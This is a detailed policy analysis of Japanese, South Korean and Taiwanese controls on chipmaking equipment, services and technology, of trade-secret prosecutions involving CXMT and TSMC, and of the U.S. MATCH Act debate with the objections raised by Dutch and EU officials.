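Japan added 23 categories of chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023, after a reported deal with the United States and the Netherlands. According to the trade site Abachy, the categories include equipment for cleaning wafers, depositing films, heat treatment, exposure, etching and inspection. The list names no country, so China is formally treated like any other destination. Japan's toolmakers have a lot at stake, since about half of their sales in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China, according to Allen and Goldston.

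METI has since extended the list, adding certain electron microscopes and technology for the newest transistor design in September 2024. A further extension took effect on 28 May 2025 and covered more chipmaking and measuring equipment, masks, materials and design software, according to TIMEWELL, which sells export-compliance tools. The company reported no substantive change to the Japanese controls in the months to August 2026.

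Japan's catch-all control for conventional weapons changed on 9 October 2025 (METI, *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について*, 2025). METI revised it because evidence had emerged since Russia's invasion of Ukraine that manufacturers were using Japanese machine tools and electronic components to make conventional weapons. For certain unlisted goods, including machine tools, integrated circuits and inspection equipment, an exporter must now apply for a licence if it confirms that they will go into conventional weapons, or if the customer's background raises concerns about weapons development. METI can also require a licence for unlisted goods and technology going to 27 trusted countries, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, if it suspects that they will end up in military use.

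Japan's revised control depends on the customer and the use, so Japan avoids the European dispute over whether China is under an arms embargo. A Japanese supplier may need a licence to send an unlisted inspection tool to a Chinese plant that makes radar chips for the army. Unlike the U.S. end-use control, the Japanese control does not cover a plant merely because it makes advanced chips.

Japan also requires companies to report some transfers of unlisted know-how before they sign the contract. METI's *「技術管理強化のための官民対話スキーム」に関するＱ＆Ａ* (2025), a set of answers for companies, mentions design and production technology for ceramic capacitors, radio-frequency filters and resists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. METI aims to decide within 30 days whether to require a licence. The scheme excludes "use" technology and information used only for inspection, testing or quality assurance.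 The scheme may slow the transfer of a production line to China, but it has little effect on repairs.

### Does Tokyo Electron need a licence to repair a machine?

Suppose a Tokyo Electron engineer who lives in Japan visits an advanced Chinese plant to repair an etching machine. The plant has no known link to weapons.

In Japan, a listed spare part needs an ordinary export licence, even if the machine it belongs to did not. A machine counts as unlisted if its listed components make up no more than 10% of it. But this exemption does not cover a listed component that the company later ships on its own as a replacement, according to *ジャーナル掲載 Q&A の修正*, an answer to an exporter from CISTEC, Japan's non-governmental export-control centre. There is no faster procedure for repairs.

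**Teaching.** The engineer needs a licence to explain a listed procedure or hand over a listed manual. METI's definition of "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair, but it separates the activities only with commas, so it is unclear whether information on repair alone counts. The U.S. definition joins them with "and", so information on repair alone does not.

**Labour.** She appears to need no licence to clean the machine, replace an unlisted part and adjust the settings if she doesn't pass on listed information. Article 25 regulates the provision of technology, and METI's definition of technology covers only information, not physical work. CSIS also found that Japan's power over services is limited to weapons of mass destruction.

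The boundary is less clear if the plant's staff watch the engineer work. METI defines "providing" as putting something in a state where others can use it. An engineer who leaves a file of listed settings on the machine has probably provided them, and METI could argue that she has also done so if she lets the staff record each step. A company that wants to avoid needing a licence therefore has to limit what its customers learn, but it can still keep their machines running.

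This fits what companies have done. In March 2024, Dutch and Japanese companies were still maintaining and repairing equipment in China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan*. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said Washington was looking into the servicing of machines that had reached China before the controls. METI may have licensed some of the work, so the report does not show that it was licence-free.

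The act does not require the engineer to get permission to leave Tokyo Electron for the Chinese plant. But she would still need a licence to provide listed technology in China, since this part of Article 25 applies to both residents and non-residents. METI would struggle to discover what she tells her new colleagues, and would find it even harder to punish her while she remains in China. If she only repairs machines, the act does not appear to apply to her.

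### South Korea's two laws

South Korea's export-control law, the Foreign Trade Act, requires licences for listed strategic goods and technology. The lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement and the three international regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. The law's catch-all and service controls are limited to weapons of mass destruction. The government also keeps a list of restricted people and companies, but bases it on UN Security Council sanctions.

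Until August 2024 the act let the government control only items that the regimes had agreed on by consensus. An amendment now also allows controls based on "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include a smaller group of allies. Allen and Goldston reported in March 2025 that South Korea had not yet used this power for chipmaking equipment. BIS had already extended the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, because it judged that South Korea lacked equivalent controls.

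The other law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, protects the country's lead in industry and covers 76 "national core technologies". Companies that work with these technologies must meet strict security requirements and get government approval before exporting them. The government also reviews foreign investment in these companies.

The industrial technology act therefore restricts even transfers that a technology's owner wants to make, such as Samsung licensing a listed memory process to a Chinese partner. The U.S. Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by CSIS, says that Seoul has used the act "on numerous occasions" to stop transfers to mainland China that would hurt Korean companies' competitiveness, even when the transfers had no direct link to weapons. A competitiveness test could cover chipmaking know-how that the Foreign Trade Act's lists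 leave out. But because the test protects Korean companies' advantages, it gives the government little reason to stop a toolmaker from repairing an ordinary machine in China.

Changing employers does not in itself appear to breach either law. An engineer who joins a Chinese competitor may use her general skills there, but she may not take protected technology with her. This distinction is easy to apply to copied files but much harder for a process she helped develop and remembers well.

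### Samsung's memory technology and CXMT

South Korean prosecutors have brought several cases over the transfer of Samsung's memory technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese DRAM maker. In January 2024 they indicted the first major defendant, a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, whom they accused of leaking the process for Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM, a national core technology. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, prosecutors said that Samsung insiders had helped him obtain the data and that it supported the first phase of CXMT's DRAM development.

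In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won, about $139,000, according to DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. An appeals court cut the prison term to six years that July because he had cooperated with the investigation, according to Financial News (2025). The Supreme Court then sent the case back, ruling that the lower courts had wrongly treated several disclosures of trade secrets as a single offence, according to the Miami Herald. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court again imposed the 200 million won fine.

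A former Samsung researcher surnamed Jeon received a seven-year prison sentence on 22 April 2026. *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* (Lee, 2026) reported that prosecutors had accused him of working with Kim to leak DRAM technology while moving to CXMT. The data described more than 600 steps in making DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison* reported that Jeon allegedly received 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) from CXMT over six years, including 300 million won in stock options.

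More cases are under way. Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) lists Jeon among ten people prosecutors indicted in 2025 over leaks to CXMT. Lee's report dates his indictment to May, but other reports date the group's to the end of the year. DIGITIMES names three other former members of Samsung's research division who took senior posts at CXMT and allegedly passed on sensitive information. One of them reportedly leads the second phase of CXMT's development project.

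These cases show that South Korean courts will imprison people for leaking chip technology, but also that prosecution can come late. If Jeon was paid for six years, much of the damage was probably done before prosecutors charged him, and a prison sentence does not take the process back from CXMT. The cases do not show how many engineers the law has deterred. They also concern people who allegedly took a company's secrets, which is a different problem from a supplier using its own knowledge to keep a Chinese plant running.

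### Taiwan's export controls

Taiwan controls strategic high-tech commodities under Article 13 of its 1993 Foreign Trade Act. It does not belong to the international export control regimes but copies their lists, and its dual-use list follows the EU's. A separate rule requires licences to export 12 categories of chipmaking equipment to China, so Taiwan is a partial exception to the CSIS finding that allies do not apply controls to China as a whole.

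Taiwan also has its own entity list, to which it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in June 2025. Three months earlier, CSIS had found that no ally had publicly imposed end-user controls on Chinese chip and AI companies like those of the United States. Taiwan's catch-all control is limited to weapons of mass destruction, and CSIS found no Taiwanese controls on services. A Taiwanese engineer who repairs a machine in China without supplying listed goods or technology therefore needs no export licence.

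### People, investment and core technologies

Taiwan uses other laws to limit contact with China's chip industry. In 2022 it amended the National Security Act to protect listed national core technologies, including processes for making chips at 14 nanometres and below. The act makes it a crime to obtain trade secrets in these technologies unlawfully and leak them. Other changes announced that year require employees in core technology fields, and those whose work receives significant government funding, to be strictly reviewed before travelling to China. Since 2002, Taiwan has limited its chip companies' investments in mainland plants.

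The travel review can stop some work that export controls would allow. A TSMC process engineer may be unable to spend a week advising a Shanghai plant, even if she takes no documents and plans to reveal no secrets. But the review depends on her job in Taiwan, not on what she would do in China, so a repair technician outside the core technologies could make the same trip without review.

It also does not stop work over the internet. In August 2024 the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which receives funding from Taiwan's government, reported that the Chinese company Bitmain had hired Taiwanese engineers to work remotely. According to the summary by Allen and Goldston, Bitmain designed and built controlled AI chips using their expertise, manufacturing by TSMC and packaging by the Taiwanese company ASE. None of the engineers had to move to China. If such engineers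 use only their own skills and no former employer's secrets, the National Security Act's protection of core technologies is little help either.

Like South Korea's laws, Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act and National Security Act do not appear to make it an offence for an engineer simply to change employer. They punish the misuse of secrets. In 2017, for example, prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer under the Trade Secrets Act with sharing sensitive information with Shanghai Huali Microelectronics, a Chinese chipmaker.

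### TSMC's 2-nanometre process and Tokyo Electron

The best-known case under Taiwan's amended National Security Act involves a Japanese company. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for a marketing job at Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit and obtained TSMC's trade secrets from former colleagues. He wanted to help Tokyo Electron win equipment orders for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In August 2025 prosecutors indicted Chen and two TSMC engineers for stealing trade secrets and using national core technologies abroad, among other charges.

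On 27 April 2026, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reported, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court convicted Chen of violating the National Security Act and other offences. Taiwan News listed the sentences:

- Chen Li-ming received 10 years; prosecutors had asked for 14.
- Chen Wei-chieh, another TSMC engineer, received six years.
- Wu Ping-jun and Ko I-ping, the TSMC engineers indicted with Chen Li-ming, received three and two years.
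- Lu I-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee, received a suspended sentence of 10 months.
- The Tokyo Electron unit received a fine of NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, which the court suspended for three years.

The defendants could appeal. Chen Wei-chieh had accessed data on TSMC's next process, 14-angstrom (1.4 nanometres), according to the news site t.media. Prosecutors pursued the Tokyo Electron unit because they concluded that it had not supervised Chen Li-ming properly. Investigators also found TSMC secrets in the unit's cloud storage, including some about processes below 14 nanometres, the Taipei Times reported.

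TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than the Tokyo Electron unit and its Japanese parent, and that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor. No Chinese company was involved, and the secrets first passed between people in Taiwan, a transfer that export controls would not normally cover. The secrecy law applied because TSMC had not agreed to share the information. It would not stop Tokyo Electron from choosing to share its own repair methods with a Chinese customer. Only Japan's export controls could do that, and only if the methods were on Japan's control list.

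The table assumes that the technology is not public. The entries on labour and rentals in South Korea and Taiwan are based on the CSIS finding that neither country controls services beyond those related to weapons of mass destruction.

| | Technology transfer | Servicing | Acts of nationals abroad | Remote computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Licence for listed technology, including teaching in person; unlisted technology can need one because of a weapons use | Licence for listed parts, software and technology; labour alone appears to need one only for weapons of mass destruction | Licence for anyone who provides listed technology in China, but apparently not for ordinary repair work | No control on ordinary rentals; a licence for online use of listed programs |
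| South Korea | Licence for strategic technology; government approval to export national core technology | Licence for listed parts and technology; labour needs one only for weapons of mass destruction | Prison for leaking national core technology to a foreign employer; no control on ordinary repair work | No control on ordinary rentals |
| Taiwan | Licence for listed technology; prison for stealing and leaking core technology | Licence for listed parts and technology; no control on labour | Prison for using stolen core technology abroad; some staff need a review before travelling to China | No control on ordinary rentals |

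## The case for controlling services and making allies match

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can usually send engineers to do hands-on repairs at advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence from their own governments. Supporters of the MATCH Act see this as one of the main remaining gaps in the controls. They want allied governments to close it within 150 days of the act becoming law, and the U.S. Commerce Department to step in if an ally does not.

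The bill's sponsors come from both parties and include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie make the fullest case for it in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that controlling chips alone is shortsighted. Chips overheat or become obsolete and need replacing every few years, so even successful smugglers have to keep bringing in more. The machines that make chips determine what China can produce for years to come, and China cannot yet build the best ones itself. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), "Without these tools, China can't make their own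 chips."

### The backfilling argument

Egan and Nie write that servicing by ASML and other companies has extended the working life of machines in China that might otherwise have become unusable. They report that experts think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without this help, but they do not say how quickly the machines would fail.

U.S. rules already prohibit KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese plants, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of the bill in the newsletter ChinaTalk. ASML and Tokyo Electron still service lithography, deposition and etching tools at plants known to make advanced chips.

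Foreign rivals can take the business that export controls force U.S. companies to give up, which supporters call backfilling. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complains that Washington has borne the cost of the controls while foreign suppliers could "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". His statement appears in a press release from Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). On this view, U.S. companies lose sales and China still gets the capability. Kevin Wolf, a former U.S. official, made the same point to the Senate in 2023.

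This argument fits some machines better than others. No U.S. company makes immersion lithography machines, so ASML does not take an American competitor's place when it repairs one. For these machines, supporters argue instead that the United States cannot cut off repairs unless the Dutch do too. In etching and deposition, Tokyo Electron competes with U.S. companies, but its engineers would struggle to maintain a Lam machine without Lam's parts, software and manuals. A Chinese plant would probably have to replace the machine with a Japanese one, which takes time and money. Unmatched U.S. service controls can therefore still do some damage, at least to Chinese plants that already use U.S. machines.

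Supporters also appeal to fairness. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts says the status quo "puts American companies last". But Washington could make competition fairer by relaxing its own rules, so fairness is a reason to pass the bill only if withholding machines and repairs holds China back.

Egan and Nie explain that supporters want a deadline and a threat because even allies who share Washington's worries face a coordination problem. Controls work only if everyone moves together, and no government wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. A credible U.S. threat could help, since a Dutch minister could then tell ASML that Japanese companies would face the same limits. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls it prudent to work with allies first and use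 extraterritorial controls second.

### Front companies and older plants

Supporters also argue that controls based on who receives a tool can be evaded. Ricketts calls them a patchwork that Beijing "easily bypasses using front companies". Chinese chipmakers can also buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). A ban on sales to the whole country would spare BIS from having to identify the real customer. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports the bill because it expects the bill to help prevent the diversion of critical technologies.

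Baumgartner's office also claims that older types of Chinese-made chips are now common in U.S. weapons systems and critical infrastructure, and compares China's chip subsidies with those that helped it dominate solar panels and electric-car batteries. This helps explain why the bill covers equipment that can make older chips, but the worry is about dependence on Chinese suppliers and would remain even if China stopped making advanced AI chips.

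### What supporters say to allies

Critics argue that tighter controls will push China to build its own machines faster. Egan and Nie reply that the present arrangement already helps China do so, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign machines they buy and the visits that come with them. They consider the lost revenue manageable because demand for AI chips is growing fast elsewhere, and they think allied relations will survive this shock, as they have survived bigger ones.

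Egan and Nie concede that Washington weakened its own request by letting U.S. companies sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking allied toolmakers to give up Chinese revenue. Allies have also heard contradictory signals, because the administration seems open to business with China and Congress is not. They therefore want the United States to tighten its chip controls too.

### The same argument about rented chips

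Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act make a similar case. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes renting chips in overseas data centres as a growing workaround for Chinese AI companies. Controlling chip sales achieves little if a Chinese company can train the same model on the same chips in Malaysia.

Nvidia can still sell its chips to the Malaysian operator, so a U.S. company loses less than when a Japanese toolmaker replaces it. Washington also depends less on allied law for advanced AI chips than for Dutch machines, because the chips are generally subject to the EAR wherever they are. The bill's supporters say BIS lacks clear power over the rental itself. Under the House version, the Commerce Department could require licenses for remote access if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff,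 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

The Remote Access Rule has since covered much of what the bill addresses, which makes the bill less urgent. Supporters can still argue that the rule needs a firmer legal basis and that BIS could withdraw it as quickly as it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, but the bill would not require BIS to keep the rule.

### Which premises can be tested

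Much of the case rests on factual claims:

- **Chinese plants cannot run foreign machines for long without the makers' help.** The evidence is in "Can Chinese chip plants do without foreign engineers?"
- **Rented chips give Chinese developers a capability they would otherwise lack, and BIS can find out who is renting.** "How much does rented computing power matter, and can it be policed?" covers both points.
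- **Allies could match U.S. controls if pressed.** This depends on the answer to "Do allied governments lack the legal power or the will?"
- **Cutting China off costs less than it gains.** The opposing evidence is in "The case that service controls cost more than they gain".

The claim that alliances can absorb another dispute is a political forecast, and it is hard to test before the dispute happens.

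### Which tools and plants the MATCH Act covers

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would ban sending certain tools anywhere in China and impose a broader ban on supplying certain plants. It would also apply to other "countries of concern", including Russia and Iran.

The countrywide ban would apply to "covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment". Officials would have to identify machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill itself lists some, including all DUV immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etch tools, which cut features into silicon at very low temperatures. These count "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the bill would cover the less accurate immersion machines that ASML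 can now export without a Dutch licence.

The other ban covers plants in countries of concern that make advanced chips, plus any facility connected with certain companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists five chipmakers: Huawei, SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Hua Hong. The bill also covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, which would make it harder for them to obtain foreign components. A new subsidiary of one of the five would be covered automatically, whereas BIS now decides such cases one by one.

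Both bans exempt existing plants in China that belong to companies from outside the countries of concern. Samsung could therefore keep running its current plants there, but a plant it built after the act passed would not be exempt.

The part of the covered facility definition that deals with named companies is not limited to plants in China, and it extends to companies that have a joint research or technology agreement with a named company. Read literally, it could cover a European chipmaker's own plant in Europe because the chipmaker does research with Huawei. The sponsors' summaries mention only the Chinese companies' plants, subsidiaries and affiliates, so the broader wording is probably a drafting mistake.

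### Repairs, updates and advice

The bill defines servicing much more broadly than any existing U.S. or allied rule. It includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, software and firmware updates, training, troubleshooting, process adjustments and passing on "industry best practices for maintenance". The definition covers both in-person and remote work, so it would remove the distinction in Dutch law between explaining a repair in Shanghai and explaining it over the phone from Veldhoven.

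The servicing control also applies to the machine, regardless of who services it. If the allies do not match U.S. controls, Commerce must require a licence for "all servicing of any applicable item" in a covered facility, with a policy of denial. An American, a Dutch engineer and a Chinese employee of ASML's local subsidiary would all need one. This addresses a weakness of the U.S.-person control, which a toolmaker can avoid by sending foreign staff. However, Washington would find it hard to enforce the rule against a Chinese plant's own technicians.

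An "applicable item" is anything that is or can be made subject to the EAR. This includes foreign products with any controlled U.S. content, so a Dutch module would count even if its U.S. content is below the usual de minimis threshold. A foreign machine would also count if it contains a chip designed or made using U.S. technology, and the bill presumes that chips in general are designed or made that way.

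The bill would also settle much of the legal doubt about whether BIS can control service work at ordinary advanced chip plants. BIS would no longer need to connect a memory plant to weapons of mass destruction, because Congress would have named both the plants and the work.

### What happens after 150 days

The bill would require U.S. officials to start negotiating as soon as it became law. They would ask each allied country that makes covered equipment to adopt the countrywide ban and to require licences, with a policy of denial, for supplying and servicing covered plants. They would have to give Congress a list of equipment and plants by day 60 and brief it on the talks by day 90. On day 150, they would have to certify that every such ally had matched the controls or name those that had not. The bill would accept other measures that have "the same practical effect", which could matter for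 governments that have no legal power over labour.

The officials may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agree. They must certify that the delay serves national security despite the risk that China will stockpile tools, and that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" under its own laws to adopt controls at least as strict. If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

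If the officials cannot certify, Commerce must act. It can claim jurisdiction over the foreign machines directly, or it can restrict the U.S. components that go into them. For example, it could bar a U.S. laser maker from supplying a foreign toolmaker that sells the finished machines to China.

The export restrictions apply only to countries that officials have named as not matching U.S. controls, but the servicing clause does not mention countries. If the Netherlands matched the controls and Japan did not, a Dutch engineer could still need a U.S. licence to service a machine. Officials could lift the requirement for Dutch items, but the text does not oblige them to.

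ChinaTalk describes the bill as making U.S. controls on chipmaking equipment almost immutable, since no president could loosen them alone. The version introduced in the House expires after five years, so that description is too strong. But the bill would still bind the next president, which is a large part of its appeal to members of Congress who doubt the administration is willing to keep the controls.

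### House and Senate versions

The Senate bill gives the administration more discretion. According to Zhang, Commerce would have to restrict foreign equipment only if diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially undermine national security. The House bill as introduced has no such condition. Both bills use the 150-day period and the extension of up to 90 days, and both would apply a policy of denial to repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese plants.

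On 22 April 2026 Baumgartner offered a complete replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill 36 to 8 that day, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment dropped cryogenic etch tools from the countrywide ban, leaving only DUV immersion lithography. The five named chipmakers would still be unable to buy the etch tools, which limits what toolmakers gained from the change.

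### The defence bill

The sponsors then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Zhang reports that Mast, Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, jointly called for this on 12 November.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her unnamed sources said House and Senate leaders had already approved this. Neither chamber had yet voted on the defence bill, and the negotiators had not released its text. Attaching a bill at this stage makes it much more likely to become law, but does not guarantee it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded negotiators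 to remove a different bill on AI chips.

The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales to China of AI chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. This would partly meet Egan and Nie's demand that U.S. companies bear costs too, although Nvidia could still seek licences for less advanced chips. Eastland reports that the act also has provisions against Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. She does not list the Remote Access Security Act among the bills that leaders agreed to attach.

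Eastland writes that, under the negotiators' change to the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML will need U.S. permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. Allied toolmakers could keep some of their service business, though Washington would still claim authority over a Dutch engineer's work on a Dutch machine.

The change also weakens the supporters' case. The sponsors wanted to leave the administration less discretion, but how much servicing China loses would depend on how BIS reviews the applications. The change could also preserve the imbalance supporters complain about. If BIS kept refusing U.S. toolmakers but approved some applications from ASML and Tokyo Electron, the allied companies would still service Chinese plants that their U.S. competitors could not.

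## The case for controls agreed among allies, not imposed on them

The European governments that oppose the MATCH Act accept much of the reasoning behind it. The Netherlands already requires licences for ASML's more precise machines, and its ministers say they share U.S. concerns about China's access to advanced chip technology. But they object to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may do in China with its own machines and engineers.

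### Who decides

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, set out the Dutch position in written answers to parliament in May 2026, published as Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026). He wrote that each country is responsible for its own export-control law, so the Netherlands does not favour any extraterritorial laws. He described the Dutch approach of country-neutral rules and case-by-case review as surgical. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would require controls that name specific countries and presume that licences will be refused.

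Dutch export law is neutral between countries, but officials can still single one out by repeatedly refusing licences. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, says that the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, in effect barred ASML from shipping its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to Chinese customers. Refusing licences works for machines and parts, but not for an engineer's labour.

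Dutch objections grew sharper as the defence bill advanced. The foreign ministry called the act's extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which cites Politico. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws and that he would try to detach the act from the defence bill. On 3 December the lower house took the unusual step of writing to Congress. Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML* reported that the letter warned that the legislation replaces partnership with coercion. A day later Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that his cabinet had written too, and he described Washington's wish to intervene in foreign companies as wrong in principle, according to Omroep Brabant's *Na Tweede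 Kamer stuurt ook kabinet een brief over exportbeperkingen ASML*.

Data on Chinese chip plants cannot settle who has the right to decide on controls, but the U.S. claim is stronger in some cases than in others. Few governments dispute that Washington may control exports of a pump made in Ohio, and states often regulate their own nationals abroad, as Dutch law does for help with weapons of mass destruction. The MATCH Act would regulate a Dutch citizen's work on a machine in China because the machine contains a U.S. component or a chip made with U.S. technology. That connection is weak, and the weaker it is, the more the U.S. claim depends on Washington's power to cut companies off from American suppliers.

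### Brussels, Paris and Tokyo

EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November, with the U.S. Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joining by video. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said afterwards that allies should discuss and agree on export controls and avoid any sense of imposition, and that Greer was willing to keep talking, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). Šefčovič also promised to do everything in the EU's power to protect European interests, according to cash.ch's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmassnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*.

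France backed the Dutch. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told reporters that the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. He was more guarded with Bloomberg, saying that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that Paris would not "react impulsively". *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) relayed that interview in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in presenting the allies as divided. On 2 December, with Jetten beside him in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron did not name the United States but said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure.

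Japan does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill, although Tokyo Electron has much to lose from it. When Japan announced its own equipment controls in March 2023, after a U.S. request, its trade minister called them part of Japan's responsibility "as a technological nation" (VOA, *Netherlands Soon to Announce Controls on IT Exports to China*, 2023). This resembles the Dutch view that an ally should adopt controls for its own reasons. Japan's silence on the bill may mean that it prefers to bargain in private, but it also leaves the Dutch without the only partner whose toolmakers face the same restrictions on the same scale.

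### The claim that nothing leaks

Šefčovič also defended the existing European system, saying there had been no leaks. Jetten similarly called the bill unnecessary given the rules and agreements already in place.

The claim is mostly plausible but too absolute if a leak means that someone obtained controlled technology without permission. VOA reported in 2023 that ASML had disclosed the "unauthorized misappropriation of data" by a former employee in China. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that U.S. officials had raised concerns with ASML about China and EUV technology. In response, the Dutch foreign ministry told parliament that Dutch authorities make their own enforcement decisions based on objective facts and their own risk assessment. The U.S. concerns do not prove a breach, and IO+ writes that ASML has shipped no EUV machines to China.

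Supporters of the bill worry mainly about what China gets legally, whether or not the export requires permission. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese plants have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Some of them make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors. A machine that ASML exported lawfully is not a leak in Šefčovič's sense, even if its owner now uses it to make AI chips. So he can be right about compliance, and the sponsors can also be right that the rules permit too much.

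The Dutch could answer that many of these machines are older models, which a targeted policy deliberately leaves unrestricted because they also make chips for cars and household appliances. But a targeted policy still has to keep the machines out of the advanced plants, and the estimate suggests that Dutch controls have only partly done so.

### The H200 licences

The most effective Dutch argument is the one Sjoerdsma made to parliament, that it is inconsistent for the United States to send very advanced AI chips to China while placing new restrictions on its allies' chipmaking tools.

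He had a specific policy to point to. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to ship Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial. It then moved to case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, provided their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay any U.S. customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for the U.S. market;
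- total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what U.S. customers have received of the same product;
- a U.S. laboratory independent of the seller will test the chips before export.

BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in AI. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for use in Shenzhen than for its subsidiary in Singapore.

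The Netherlands also reviews exports of ASML's machines case by case. Washington thus adopted for its most valuable chip company the method that the MATCH Act would reject for allied toolmakers. The conditions on U.S. supply also make the policy look partly commercial, so it is harder to persuade allies that the demands on them are only about security.

The comparison has limits. As Egan and Nie argue, machines matter for longer than chips, so a government could reasonably be stricter about machines. Congress did not make the January decision, and the negotiators want to limit AI chip sales in the same defence bill. Nvidia has also stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The inconsistency gives allies good reason to doubt Washington's motives, but it does not show that servicing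 advanced Chinese plants is harmless.

### Kevin Wolf's proposal

Kevin Wolf, who ran U.S. export controls under President Obama, offers the most developed alternative to forcing controls on allies. His *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) argues that controls that only the United States applies eventually defeat themselves, because they give U.S. companies and their foreign competitors a reason to develop technology abroad without American content. How long this takes depends on the technology. Wolf accepts that such controls are sometimes justified, but wants the other producing countries to impose the same controls themselves.

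Wolf thinks that allied governments cannot do this with the laws they have, because those laws follow the consensus regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. He therefore proposes an additional regime of like-minded states, which would identify:

- weapons-related items that the existing regimes cannot add because Russia has a veto;
- items that fall outside those regimes' mandates but matter strategically, particularly for China and Russia;
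- items that governments use to abuse human rights;
- unlisted items, and activities such as servicing, that support dangerous end uses and end users.

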